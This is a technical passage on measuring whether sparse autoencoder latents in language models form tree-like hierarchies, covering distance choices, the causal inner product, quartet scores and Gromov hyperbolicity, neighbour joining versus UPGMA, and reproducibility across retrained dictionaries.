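The negative logarithm of the cosine is an exact correction under the same perpendicular model. The cosine of a parent and child is the parent's length divided by the child's, so cosines multiply along a path and their negative logarithms add. In the example, the cosine of "mathematics" and "algebra" is 0.71, which has a negative logarithm of 0.35. The cosine of "algebra" and "geometry" is 0.5, which has a negative logarithm of 0.69, twice 0.35 before rounding. This logarithmic distance is a tree metric that places "mathematics" correctly. It works only among latents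 with a common part, since a cosine of 0 gives an infinite distance and a negative cosine has no real logarithm.

A more serious problem is that a child latent's decoder may contain only the extra part. In the SAE that Muchane and colleagues designed, a "dog" latent contributes the general direction, a "corgi" latent can fire only when "dog" does, and the "corgi" latent adds just what is specific to corgis. This is an efficient way to represent a hierarchy, but the extra parts are perpendicular in the model above, so every pair of latents is then 2 apart and they form a star. The near-perpendicular parents and children that *Tree SAE* found in trained dictionaries fit this description. (Absorption does the opposite and folds the parent's direction into the child's.)

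For such dictionaries, a star is weak evidence about the model's concepts. A researcher could instead estimate the whole direction of each concept by averaging the model's activations over the tokens where its latent fires and subtracting the average over all tokens. This restores the parent's contribution and the length. It also includes anything else that tends to accompany the concept, such as grammar or tone, so the resulting tree might reflect those.

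### Nested activations and distance

Activation distances between nested latents do not form a tree. One simple activation distance is the symmetric difference, the number of tokens on which exactly one of two latents fires. It equals the squared Euclidean distance between the latents' lists of zeros and ones, so the failure is not caused by leaving the distance unsquared.

Let "mathematics" fire on 100 tokens. "Algebra" fires on 40 of them and "geometry" on another 30, and an unrelated latent, "French", fires on 50 tokens outside mathematics. The groups are perfectly nested or disjoint. The distances from "mathematics" are 60 to "algebra", 70 to "geometry" and 150 to "French". "Algebra" is 70 from "geometry" and 90 from "French", and "geometry" is 80 from "French". The sums are:

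- Mathematics–algebra + geometry–French: 60 + 80 = 140
- Mathematics–geometry + algebra–French: 70 + 90 = 160
- Mathematics–French + algebra–geometry: 150 + 70 = 220

The two largest sums differ by 60, so a perfect hierarchy violates the four-point condition. Each of the 40 algebra tokens separates "mathematics" and "algebra", which fire, from "geometry" and "French", which don't. Each of the 30 geometry tokens separates "mathematics" and "geometry" from the other two. These splits group the parent with different children, and no tree can contain both.

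Activation similarity has the same defect. If the latents fire with equal strength on all their tokens, the squared distances 2 − 2s give sums of 2.74, 2.90 and 4.

Without "mathematics", the three remaining latents are disjoint. The distance between any two disjoint latents is the sum of the numbers of tokens on which each fires, so the distances fit a star tree. The symmetric difference therefore either produces a false conflict or misses the grouping of "algebra" with "geometry". A distance that forced every path between siblings through their parent would avoid this, but a researcher would need to know the tree already to compute it.

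Activation distances are still useful for testing whether joint firing has a tree-like pattern among latents that overlap, such as several latents for legal language that often fire together. Counting joint firing within a paragraph instead of on a single token would also let "algebra" and "geometry" overlap, but the tree would then describe which topics occur together. Counting pairs directly remains the right test for nesting.

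### The whitened inner product

The best-known geometric account of concept hierarchies in language models uses a different inner product. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the model's last step, which scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with that token's "unembedding" vector. They place one concept under another if all the words for the first are also words for the second. For example, "mammal" comes under "animal" because every mammal word is an animal word.

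They require that moving the activation towards "animal" makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and all other words must have an inner product of 0 (after a suitable choice of origin). The inner product shared by the animal words gives the vector a natural length. They then prove that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's. They stress that this result needs the lengths and that "mere directions would not suffice". Unit-length decoders pose the same difficulty.

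Perpendicular here refers to a "causal inner product". Its purpose is to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject. Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlation:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary. The inner product of u and v, each a difference between two unembedding vectors, is then uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

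Decoder directions need the inverse of the transformation used for unembedding vectors because they are components of the model's activations. Park and colleagues multiply unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and activations by Σ^(1/2), which preserves the model's token scores. The inner product of two decoder directions is therefore d_jᵀΣd_k. Using Σ⁻¹ by mistake can reverse the sign of their cosine similarity. Suppose the unembedding vectors have variances of 4 and 0.25 along two uncorrelated axes. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, then have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with Σ and −0.88 with Σ⁻¹.

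With Σ, and ignoring the normalisation just before the output, the measure compares how two directions at the final layer change the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary, relative to the average change. This comparison is the direction factor in causal similarity, without the activation factor. The measure requires no intervention on the model, despite its name, and doesn't cover what earlier layers do with a latent.

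Hierarchical orthogonality is weaker than the condition for a tree metric, because it doesn't make the extra parts of siblings perpendicular to each other. In an example adapted from *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of this work, six tokens have perpendicular whitened vectors of length 1, and an invented category contains the first three, a, b and c. With the lengths that Park and colleagues prescribe, the category's vector is (a + b + c)/3. The difference between a and this vector is perpendicular to it, as the theorem requires. But the squared distance from a to b is 2, while the squared distances from a to the parent and from the parent to b add up to only 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the parent can't lie between its children on any tree.

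The critique's main point is that the category was made up. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, and the theorem then holds for any consistent set of categories. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 0.02. The critique found similar orthogonality for joy and sadness, for nonsensical categories and for an untrained random unembedding matrix.

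This undermines orthogonality as evidence, but not all of Park and colleagues' results. They took 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words. The held-out words projected onto these vectors much as the theory predicts. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the projections no longer matched the prediction, so high dimension alone can't explain the original match.

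Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that in Gemma 2B the difference between child and parent was close to perpendicular to the parent. Randomly reassigning parents gave clearly different angles, so the angle carries some information about the hierarchy. But a model based only on how often words appear near each other produced the same pattern, so tree-like directions may reflect the statistics of text without the language model having any mechanism that uses the hierarchy. Their main comparison between predicted and actual geometry gave similar results with and without whitening, which makes it hard to argue that whitening is essential.

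Their results also suggest that a tree built from directions can recover only close relationships. For words about organisms, they fitted a curve in which association is multiplied by e^(−1.235), or about 0.29, with each step along the WordNet tree. If cosines followed this curve, a parent and child would have a cosine of 0.29, siblings 0.085 and first cousins, four steps apart, 0.007, which is below the 0.02 expected of random directions. The logarithmic distance would be exactly additive on such data, but noise would make it unreliable for more distant relatives.

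Researchers still use the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) interprets values near 0 as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. Values near 0 are also common between random directions, so values well away from 0 are more informative. Both need a comparison with shuffled tokens.

### Where parents go and which latents to include

Because most tree-building methods put every item at a tip, a parent that belongs at an inner node appears at the end of a branch of length 0. For a parent p and two children c₁ and c₂ on separate branches below it, the length of that branch is

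(D(p, c₁) + D(p, c₂) − D(c₁, c₂)) / 2

where D is the squared or other additive distance. The earlier examples give different answers. For "mathematics" with its original length, the result is (1 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0, so it lies exactly between "algebra" and "geometry". After scaling to unit length, it is about 0.09 off the path. For the invented category of three tokens, the result is −1/3, which no tree allows. With the symmetric difference it is 30, the number of tokens on which "mathematics" fires without either child.

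Negative branch lengths are worth checking for separately, because four different latents can satisfy the four-point condition even when one of them needs a negative branch. This happens with the invented category and its three tokens, where all three sums equal 8/3.

Even in a perfect hierarchy, a parent, two of its children and an outsider form a star. Including many parents therefore adds sets of four that provide no information about how features group. A cleaner design is to score the most specific latents first, take candidate parents from the nesting test, and then use the formula to check whether each parent lies where it should.

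A dictionary with many near-copies of the same latent can look like a tree even if it isn't one. If A and B are identical, AC + BD and AD + BC are the same sum, so the four-point condition holds unless CD is larger than AC + AD. That can happen with squared distances but not with distances on a tree. Keeping one latent from each set of copies avoids the problem.

It is harder to decide whether to keep rare and weak latents. Suvorikova and colleagues measure a latent's energy, the average of its squared activation, and compare SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. Across three small language models and two dictionary widths, the weakest latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between SAEs. The strongest, with about half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. Weak latents are therefore much less reproducible, and a tree built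 from them may not reappear after retraining. But a very specific child latent is often weak because its concept is rare, so an energy threshold can remove the lowest level of a real hierarchy. It is best to set the threshold on separate text and report the scores with and without it.

Grandien and colleagues' graph includes only latents that have at least one parent or child. This filter suits a study of how good the parent–child relations are, but in a test of whether a dictionary is hierarchical, it would discard much of the evidence against hierarchy. A test that uses it should therefore report the share of latents left out.

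| Distance | Meaning of "hierarchical" that it tests | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Squared decoder distance, original lengths | Each child adds a perpendicular part to its parent | Gives a star if child latents contain only the added part |
| Squared decoder distance, unit length | Directions of similar original length form nested clusters | A perfect hierarchy can fail when a parent is a tip |
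| Plain decoder distance | None exactly | Can select the wrong grouping when branches differ in length |
| Negative logarithm of the decoder cosine | Each child adds a perpendicular part, with lengths unknown | Undefined for cosines of 0 or less, and noisy for distant relatives |
| Symmetric difference or activation similarity | Latents that fire together form nested clusters | Perfectly nested latents fail, and disjoint siblings form a star |
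| Causal similarity | Removing related latents changes the output in related ways | Latents that never fire together score 0 if the output is linear |
| Causal inner product | Related directions change the scores of the same tokens | Random and invented categories also look perpendicular |

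## Scoring tree-likeness from groups of four

Distances between real latents will not fit a tree exactly, so a researcher needs to measure the misfit. Several scores do this, all starting from the three sums of paired distances in a group of four latents. The scores can rank the same latents in opposite orders because some compare the misfit with the length of the inner branch and others with the overall scale of the distances.

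### From groups of four to a whole tree

Let s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃ be the three sums in increasing order, so that the four-point condition is s₂ = s₃. A table of distances meets it for every four items if and only if one tree fits the whole table. The inner branch explains why a tree metric meets the condition, but not why a table that meets it must come from a tree. Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, state this equivalence and define a quantity that helps to explain it, the Gromov product:

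(x|y)_w = ½ [D(x, w) + D(y, w) − D(x, y)]

Here D is the distance, and w is any item, which serves as the root. On a tree, the product is the length of path from w that x and y share. The four-point condition is equivalent to

(x|z)_w ≥ min{(x|y)_w, (y|z)_w}

for every choice of the four items. So if x and y share a path of length t, and y and z do too, then x and z also share one. For any t, this sorts the items that lie at least t from w into groups that do not overlap, and a larger t can only divide those groups further. The groups for all values of t are therefore nested or disjoint. By the result that Steel states, they are the clusters of one rooted tree, and the values of t at which they divide give its branch lengths.

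### The quartet score

Holland (2001), in *Evolutionary Analyses of Large Data Sets*, developed a score for each quartet, and Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, published it as a check to make before building a tree:

quartet score = (s₃ − s₂) / (s₃ − s₁)

The score is 0 if the quartet fits a tree and 1 if the two smaller sums are equal and the third is larger. If all three sums are equal, the formula gives 0/0, and *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* sets the score to 0.

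The same paper illustrates the score with a box that has one item attached to each corner. The long side of the box has length (s₃ − s₁)/2 and separates the two pairs in the best-supported grouping. The short side has length (s₃ − s₂)/2 and separates the pairs in a competing grouping. The quartet score is the short side divided by the long side. On a tree, the short side has length zero and the long side is the inner branch. When the score is 1, the box is a square and the data support two groupings equally.

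Holland and colleagues plot a histogram of the scores of all quartets, which they call a δ plot. They also average the scores of the quartets containing each item to find the items most involved in conflict. Removing those items made the estimated trees more accurate. In simulations, the averages could identify a single sequence with two parents if the parents were different enough and neither contributed much more than the other. The same limits should apply to latents, so a "deceptive flattery" latent should stand out only if deception and flattery are far apart and the latent draws on both to a similar degree.

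### Deviations measured in units of distance

Gromov's deviation for a quartet is (s₃ − s₂)/2, the short side of the box. It is also the smallest amount we must subtract from the right-hand side of the inequality above to make it true for those four items. The maximum over all quartets is the Gromov hyperbolicity of the set. Dividing it by the largest distance in the set gives the relative hyperbolicity, which does not depend on the units. Researchers also report an average version, which uses the mean deviation instead of the maximum.

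Only the maximum, not the average, guarantees that some tree fits the distances to within a known error. Houedry and colleagues cite Gromov's theorem that, for n items with hyperbolicity δ, some tree reproduces every distance to within 2δ log₂(n − 2). For 1,000 latents with a worst-case relative hyperbolicity of 0.01, the error is at most 20% of the largest distance. But a few unusual quartets can determine the maximum, so *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2025) examines the whole distribution of deviations.

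Gray, Bryant and Greenhill (2010), in *On the shape and fabric of human history*, use a third score, the Q-residual. They rescale the distances to a mean of 1, then average (s₃ − s₂)² over all quartets. They prefer the Q-residual to the quartet score because they find that dividing by s₃ − s₁ obscures some of the signal.

The following three quartets show how the scores differ. Suppose they all come from a set whose squared distances have a mean of 8 and a maximum of 10.

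- **Tree-like:** "algebra" and "geometry" are 4 apart, and so are "dogs" and "cats". "Algebra" and "dogs" are 10 apart, and the other three distances are 9.
- **Conflicting:** "forged invoice", "genuine invoice", "deceptive flattery" and "heartfelt flattery" differ in topic, in honesty or in both. A difference in topic contributes 6 to the squared distance, and a difference in honesty contributes 4.
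- **Unrelated:** four latents with nothing in common have distances of 9.7 and 9.7, 9.8 and 9.8, and 9.9 and 9.9 in the three pairings.

| Quartet | s₁, s₂, s₃ | Quartet score | Deviation / largest distance | Q-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | 8, 18, 19 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0.5/10 = 0.05 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| Conflicting | 8, 12, 20 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 64/64 = 1 |
| Unrelated | 19.4, 19.6, 19.8 | 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 | 0.1/10 = 0.01 | 0.04/64 = 0.0006 |

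All three scores are high for the conflicting quartet. Of the other two quartets, the tree-like one has a much lower quartet score, but the unrelated one, which has almost no inner branch, has a lower relative deviation and Q-residual.

### The largest possible values

A relative deviation of 0.4 is close to the maximum of 0.5. Let p and q be the two distances that make up s₃, with p ≥ q. They are the diagonals of a quadrilateral whose four sides make up s₁ and s₂. By the triangle inequality, each diagonal is no longer than either path along the sides that joins its ends. Adding the four inequalities gives s₃ ≤ s₁ + s₂, which is at most 2s₂. The deviation (s₃ − s₂)/2 is therefore at most s₃/4, which is at most p/2 and so at most half the largest distance. Four points on a ring reach this maximum if neighbours are 1 apart and opposite points are 2 apart.

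The ceiling is lower for ordinary Euclidean distances, because no flat square has diagonals twice as long as its sides. Ptolemy's inequality says that pq is at most the sum of the products of opposite sides. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so these products are at most s₁²/4 and s₂²/4. It follows that pq ≤ s₂²/2, and that the deviation is at most

½ (p + q − √(2pq))

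If q is at least half of p, this expression is largest when q = p, where it equals (1 − √2/2)p, or about 0.293p. If q is less than half of p, the triangle inequality gives s₂ ≥ p, so the deviation is at most q/2, which is less than 0.25p. The deviation is therefore never more than about 0.293p, and a square attains this maximum.

Squared Euclidean distances, which suit a hierarchy of perpendicular parts, need not obey the triangle inequality, but their ceiling is still 0.5. In any quadrilateral, the sum of the squares of the four sides is at least the sum of the squares of the two diagonals, which again gives s₃ ≤ s₁ + s₂. The same square of latents scores 0.293 with plain distances and 0.5 with squared ones, although its quartet score is 1 both times.

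Some papers report twice the quantity defined here. Khan and colleagues divide 2δ by the largest distance so that the result runs from 0 to 1. On their scale, the maximum for Euclidean distances is about 0.586, and a value of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 here.

### Random directions look like a tree on one score only

The disagreement over unrelated latents matters in practice because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.0208.

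The plain distance between two directions of length 1 is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. This is close to √2 (1 − c/2) when c is small, so the distances have a mean of about 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.0147. A sum of two distances has a standard deviation of 0.0208. The three sums in a quartet behave almost like independent draws from the same normal distribution, and the largest of three such draws exceeds the middle one by 0.846 standard deviations on average. The mean gap s₃ − s₂ is therefore about 0.0176, and the mean deviation is half that, 0.0088. In a set of 1,000 random directions, the largest distance is about 1.48, so the average relative hyperbolicity is about 0.006.

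The mean quartet score is 0.5 by symmetry. No pairing is favoured, and the middle sum, s₂, is as likely to lie near s₃ as near s₁. The ratios (s₃ − s₂)/(s₃ − s₁) and (s₂ − s₁)/(s₃ − s₁) therefore have equal expected values, which must be 0.5 because the ratios always add up to 1.

Random directions form a noisy star, and both scores are correct for that shape. Relative hyperbolicity is low because a star is a tree and fits these distances closely. The quartet score is 0.5 because the tiny inner branches come from noise and give no consistent grouping. The average long side of the box, (s₃ − s₁)/2, divided by the largest distance, distinguishes this case from a real hierarchy. It is about 0.012 for random directions and 0.55 for the tree-like quartet in the table.

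The problem remains when the distances are squared. The average relative hyperbolicity rises only to about 0.011, and the mean quartet score stays at 0.5. With plain distances, the Q-residual is about 0.00025, lower than any average that Gray and colleagues report for real languages.

### Scores from languages and canoes

Holland and colleagues applied their plots to three biological data sets, using distances calculated from aligned sequences, gene order and the lengths of DNA fragments. Gray and colleagues used the quartet score and the Q-residual to test whether languages and cultures evolve in a tree-like way. Their basic vocabulary data record which languages have related words for the same meanings, and their typological data record features such as word order.

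| Data | Mean quartet score | Mean Q-residual |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Polynesian vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Vocabulary of English, Dutch and 10 related languages | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 20 Indo-European languages, vocabulary | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| The same 20 languages, typology | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 20 Austronesian languages, vocabulary | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| The same 20 languages, typology | 0.44 | 0.05 |
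| Pacific canoes, functional traits | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Pacific canoes, symbolic traits | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The same languages look much more tree-like in their vocabulary than in their typology on both scores. Gray and colleagues suggest that neighbouring languages borrow grammatical features more readily than basic words. A score for latents likewise depends on the evidence used to compare them as well as on the latents themselves.

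Functional canoe traits, which affect how a canoe sails, have a higher quartet score than symbolic traits such as decoration, but a lower Q-residual. Polynesian vocabulary likewise has a higher quartet score but a lower Q-residual than vocabulary from the language group that includes English and Dutch. The order within each pair therefore depends on which score a researcher reports.

Averages for individual languages help locate conflict, but they can miss it. Sranan, a creole of Surinam, has words from both English and Dutch. Its quartet score of 0.29 is the highest in its group, whose mean is 0.23. Hawaiian also has a mixed history, since settlers probably came from the Marquesas and the language later changed through contact with Tahiti. Yet its score is only 0.33, among the lowest of the Polynesian languages. Marquesan and Tahitian are close relatives, so this may reflect the limit that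 Holland and colleagues found in simulations. A latent with two similar parents could go undetected in the same way.

No accepted threshold separates tree-like data from the rest. *A test statistic to quantify treelikeness in phylogenetics* (Cherryh, Minh and Lanfear, 2021) lists studies that treated mean quartet scores of 0.11 and 0.28 as signs of conflict, and another that treated 0.18 as tree-like. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East Polynesian lunar calendars* (2026) reports scores such as 0.21 for a calendar from the Marquesas and 0.31 for one from the northern Cook Islands, and then builds a tree.

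Significance tests have not solved this problem. Gray and colleagues tried several for both scores and found none that was powerful and robust enough. Cherryh and colleagues simulated species that had exchanged DNA and compared each mean quartet score with scores from data simulated on a fitted tree. The test detected 98% of cases when a single exchange replaced half of the DNA, but it could not reject a tree when they varied the number of exchanges instead. A mean score may therefore be poor at detecting many small conflicts spread across a dictionary.

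### Sampling quartets and estimating error

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 quartets, or about 41 billion for 1,000 latents and 2.7 quadrillion for a dictionary of 16,000. Gray and colleagues print a divisor of 12, which would count each quartet twice. In *Delta Plots*, Paradis documents an R function that scores every quartet and warns that its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of items.

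One way to reduce the computation is to score fewer items. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* scores random samples of 50 societies, each with 230,300 quartets. For latents, drawing random quartets from the full set is usually better. Quartet scores lie between 0 and 1 and typically have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so 100,000 random quartets estimate the mean with a standard error of about 0.001. With 1,000 latents, each appears in about 400 of those quartets, so its own mean has a standard error of about 0.015.

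A random sample of quartets may not include the one with the largest deviation, so the sample maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Houedry and colleagues describe a large tree with four extra points attached far from the rest. Those points can determine the hyperbolicity of the whole set, but a small random sample will probably miss them. The 99th percentile is safer to report, since 1,000 of 100,000 sampled quartets lie above it.

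Random quartets also consist mostly of unrelated latents. Suppose that 1,000 latents form 100 families of 10, with no relationship between families. About 95% of random quartets then draw their latents from four different families, which gives noisy stars with a mean score of 0.5. Even if every other quartet fitted a tree perfectly, the overall mean would be about 0.47. A researcher can instead test whether families separate by drawing two latents from each of two families, and test the structure within a family by drawing all four from it. As in the nesting test, the researcher should choose the families beforehand, without using the distances being tested.

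The standard error of 0.001 measures only the error from sampling quartets, not how much the score would change with other latents or other text. Quartets share items, so even billions of them are not billions of independent observations. For example, the 38 Polynesian languages form 73,815 quartets, and treating those as independent would give the mean score a standard error of about 0.001. But the averages for individual languages have a standard deviation of 0.043. If the languages are a random sample from a larger family, the standard error of a mean over groups of four is approximately 4 × 0.043/√38, or 0.028.

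The bootstrap gives such an interval directly. A researcher draws latents with replacement, recalculates the mean score and repeats this many times. The researcher should leave out quartets that contain two copies of the same latent, because they almost always fit a tree.

Distances that depend on activations also vary with the text. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (Chakerian and Holmes, 2010) describes the usual method for species, which resamples the columns of aligned DNA sequences. For latents, the equivalent is to resample whole documents, since neighbouring tokens are not independent, and recompute the distances each time. The gap s₃ − s₂ cannot be negative, so noise raises the score of a perfect tree above 0, and an interval that excludes 0 is not evidence of real conflict. Resampling documents does not change the distances between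 decoder directions, for which the relevant variation comes from retraining the SAE.

### What an average can hide

A low average may establish little about whether distances fit a tree. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared whole models by giving 10,000 prompts to 32 language models and converting each response into a vector. The distance between two models is the average Euclidean distance between their responses to the same prompt. The mean of (s₃ − s₂)/2, divided by the largest distance, was 0.015, both for whole responses and for a second measure that compared individual tokens. The maximum was 0.125 for whole responses and 0.155 for tokens. Qiao and colleagues conclude that departures from a tree are small on average but larger in places.

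The 32 models had a mean score of 0.015, more than twice the 0.006 expected for random directions. Yet 21 of the models had their nearest neighbour in their own family, such as Claude or Llama, while random directions have no families. The mean alone therefore cannot show which set is more hierarchical.

Dividing by the largest distance also makes the misfit look smaller. The largest distance between whole responses was 111.8, so the mean deviation was about 1.7 and the maximum about 14. The closest two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were only 6.8 apart. GPT-2, a much older model, had an average distance of 88.5 from the others and is probably in the pair that is farthest apart. If removing it halved the largest distance, the same deviations among the other models would be twice as large relative to that distance.

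An average can also hide a single item that does not fit anywhere on the tree. Each model belongs to one in eight of the 35,960 quartets. If every quartet with one particular model had a relative deviation of 0.12, and all the others fitted a tree exactly, the mean would be 0.12/8 = 0.015. Among 1,000 latents, each belongs to one in 250 quartets, so a latent with the same amount of conflict would raise the overall mean by about 0.0005. The average over that latent's own quartets would still be 0.12, so a search for concepts with several parents needs a score for each latent.

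## Building trees and split networks

Trees and networks show which latents group together, whereas quartet scores computed from the same distances measure only conflict. *The Mathematics of Phylogenomics* (Pachter and Sturmfels, 2008) describes neighbour joining, the method most biologists choose, as a map from all tables of distances onto those that fit a tree. Even random directions give a fully branching tree with plausible-looking pairs, so the tree alone is not evidence of a hierarchy. The evidence comes from how well the tree fits the distances and whether it reappears in new data.

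### Neighbour joining

Neighbour joining starts with a star and merges two tips at a time. Suppose that five latents have these squared distances:

| | Lying | Forged invoice | Compliments | Wedding toast | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 0 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Forged invoice | 7 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Compliments | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wedding toast | 11 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Polynomial | 9 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
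| Total | 33 | 48 | 31 | 46 | 42 |

The closest two latents are "lying" and "compliments". They are close because both are broad and have short branches of their own, although they belong to different groups. Neighbour joining corrects for this by choosing the pair with the lowest value of

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) D(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

Here n is the number of tips, D is the distance between two tips, and R is a tip's total distance to all the others. "Lying" and "forged invoice" have the lowest Q in the table, 3 × 7 − 33 − 48 = −60, compared with 3 × 6 − 33 − 31 = −46 for "lying" and "compliments". Lengthening one tip's own branch by c lowers every Q by 2c, so it cannot change which pair has the lowest value.

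The merge creates a new node u. The branch from i to u has the length

D(i, j)/2 + (R(i) − R(j)) / (2(n − 2))

For "lying" this is 3.5 + (33 − 48)/6 = 1, which leaves 7 − 1 = 6 for "forged invoice". The node u then replaces both latents in the table, and its distance to any other tip k is

D(u, k) = (D(i, k) + D(j, k) − D(i, j)) / 2

The node joining the deception pair is at distance 5 from "compliments", 10 from "wedding toast" and 8 from "polynomial". The next round uses this smaller table and pairs "compliments" with "wedding toast". In the finished tree, an inner branch of length 3 leads to the deception pair and one of length 1 leads to the compliments pair. The path length between any two features equals their original distance, because the original distances form a tree metric.

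### Average-linkage clustering

Many plots of latents use average-linkage clustering instead, which biologists call UPGMA. It repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one member from each. The method assumes that all tips are equally far from the root.

On the table above, UPGMA first merges "lying" with "compliments" at a distance of 6. It then adds "polynomial" at an average distance of 8, "wedding toast" at 10 and "forged invoice" at 12. The resulting tree lacks both inner branches of the true tree, even though the data contain no noise.

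In the model where each concept adds a perpendicular part to its parent, a tip's distance from the root is the squared length of its direction. UPGMA assumes that all tips are equally far from the root, so the latents would all need to have had the same original length, which is unlikely in a mixture of broad and narrow concepts. Scaling the directions to length 1 afterwards does not fix this, because it distorts the distances. UPGMA does supply a root, but the root is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

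### How much error neighbour joining tolerates

Atteson proved that neighbour joining recovers the correct tree if every distance is wrong by less than half the length of the shortest inner branch, a result that Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter discuss in *Why neighbor-joining works*. The lengths of the tips' own branches don't matter because they don't affect the merges. In the example, the shortest inner branch has length 1, so errors below 0.5 are harmless.

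Mihaescu and colleagues also prove that neighbour joining recovers any branch more than four times as long as the largest error. With errors of up to 0.7, the method would still be guaranteed to recover the deception branch, which has length 3, but not the whole example tree.

These conditions are hard to meet for a large set of latents. If the noise in the cosines is as large as the chance cosines between random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which have a standard deviation of about 0.021, then squared distances between directions of length 1 are typically wrong by about 0.04. Among the 499,500 pairs formed by 1,000 latents, the worst error is likely to be about 0.2. Every inner branch would then have to be longer than 0.4, while the squared distance between unrelated latents is only 2.

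Neighbour joining often succeeds anyway. Mihaescu and colleagues prove that for up to seven tips it finds the right tree whenever the smallest of the three sums gives the right grouping for every quartet. They give a counterexample with eight tips, so larger trees need a further condition on how the quartets fit together. They also give a five-tip case in which neighbour joining builds the correct tree even though the smallest sum gives the wrong grouping for one quartet.

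### Checking a tree

The cophenetic correlation measures how closely a tree reproduces the distances used to build it:

r = Σ(D − D̄)(T − T̄) / √(Σ(D − D̄)² × Σ(T − T̄)²)

The sums run over all pairs of tips. D is the original distance, T is the path length in the tree, and D̄ and T̄ are their averages. In a UPGMA tree, T is the distance at which the two tips first fall into the same group. For the five latents, r is 1 for the neighbour-joining tree and 0.63 for the UPGMA tree.

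The correlation is hard to interpret without a comparison. A fully branching tree with 20 tips has 37 branch lengths to fit to 190 distances. Even if the distances are pure noise, the best-fitting lengths on an arbitrary tree give an r of about 0.4. For a perfect star with equal branches, r is undefined because the distances are all the same.

Branch support tests whether each group depends on the particular documents sampled. A researcher resamples the documents, perhaps 1,000 times, and rebuilds the tree each time. A branch's support is the share of these trees that contain its split. Steel shows that the groups found in more than half of a set of rooted trees always form a tree. Any two such groups must occur together in at least one of the trees, so they are nested or disjoint. This majority-rule tree is a better summary than any single tree because it leaves out weakly supported branches.

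Rare documents can make resampling unreliable. Suvorikova and colleagues used resampling to compute intervals for how closely two dictionaries correspond. On artificial data, their 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time. In a separate test, rare documents with a large influence lowered this figure to well below 95%. Support for a branch that separates rare latents may similarly depend on a few documents.

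High support doesn't show that a branch is correct, because an unsuitable distance can produce the same wrong grouping in every resample. With decoder distances, every branch gets 100% support, even among random directions, so the only useful test is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed.

Retraining also affects activation distances. In one comparison of five small SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues found a standard error of 0.0038 from the choice of seed and 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

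### Matching latents across dictionaries

Two trees can be compared only if they have the same tips, but latent 512 in one dictionary does not correspond to latent 512 in another. The first step is to discard dead latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) keeps a latent only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1.

The standard way to match the remaining latents is the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one to one to maximize average similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran it separately on encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this test for two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M with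 identical data. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules selected nearly identical sets of matched latents. The study trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and measured how often a latent from one SAE had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in another. On average, about 75% of latents had such a match, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

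Training settings strongly affect whether latents are stable across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If most latents do not reappear with a new seed, a tree of the whole dictionary cannot be reproduced.

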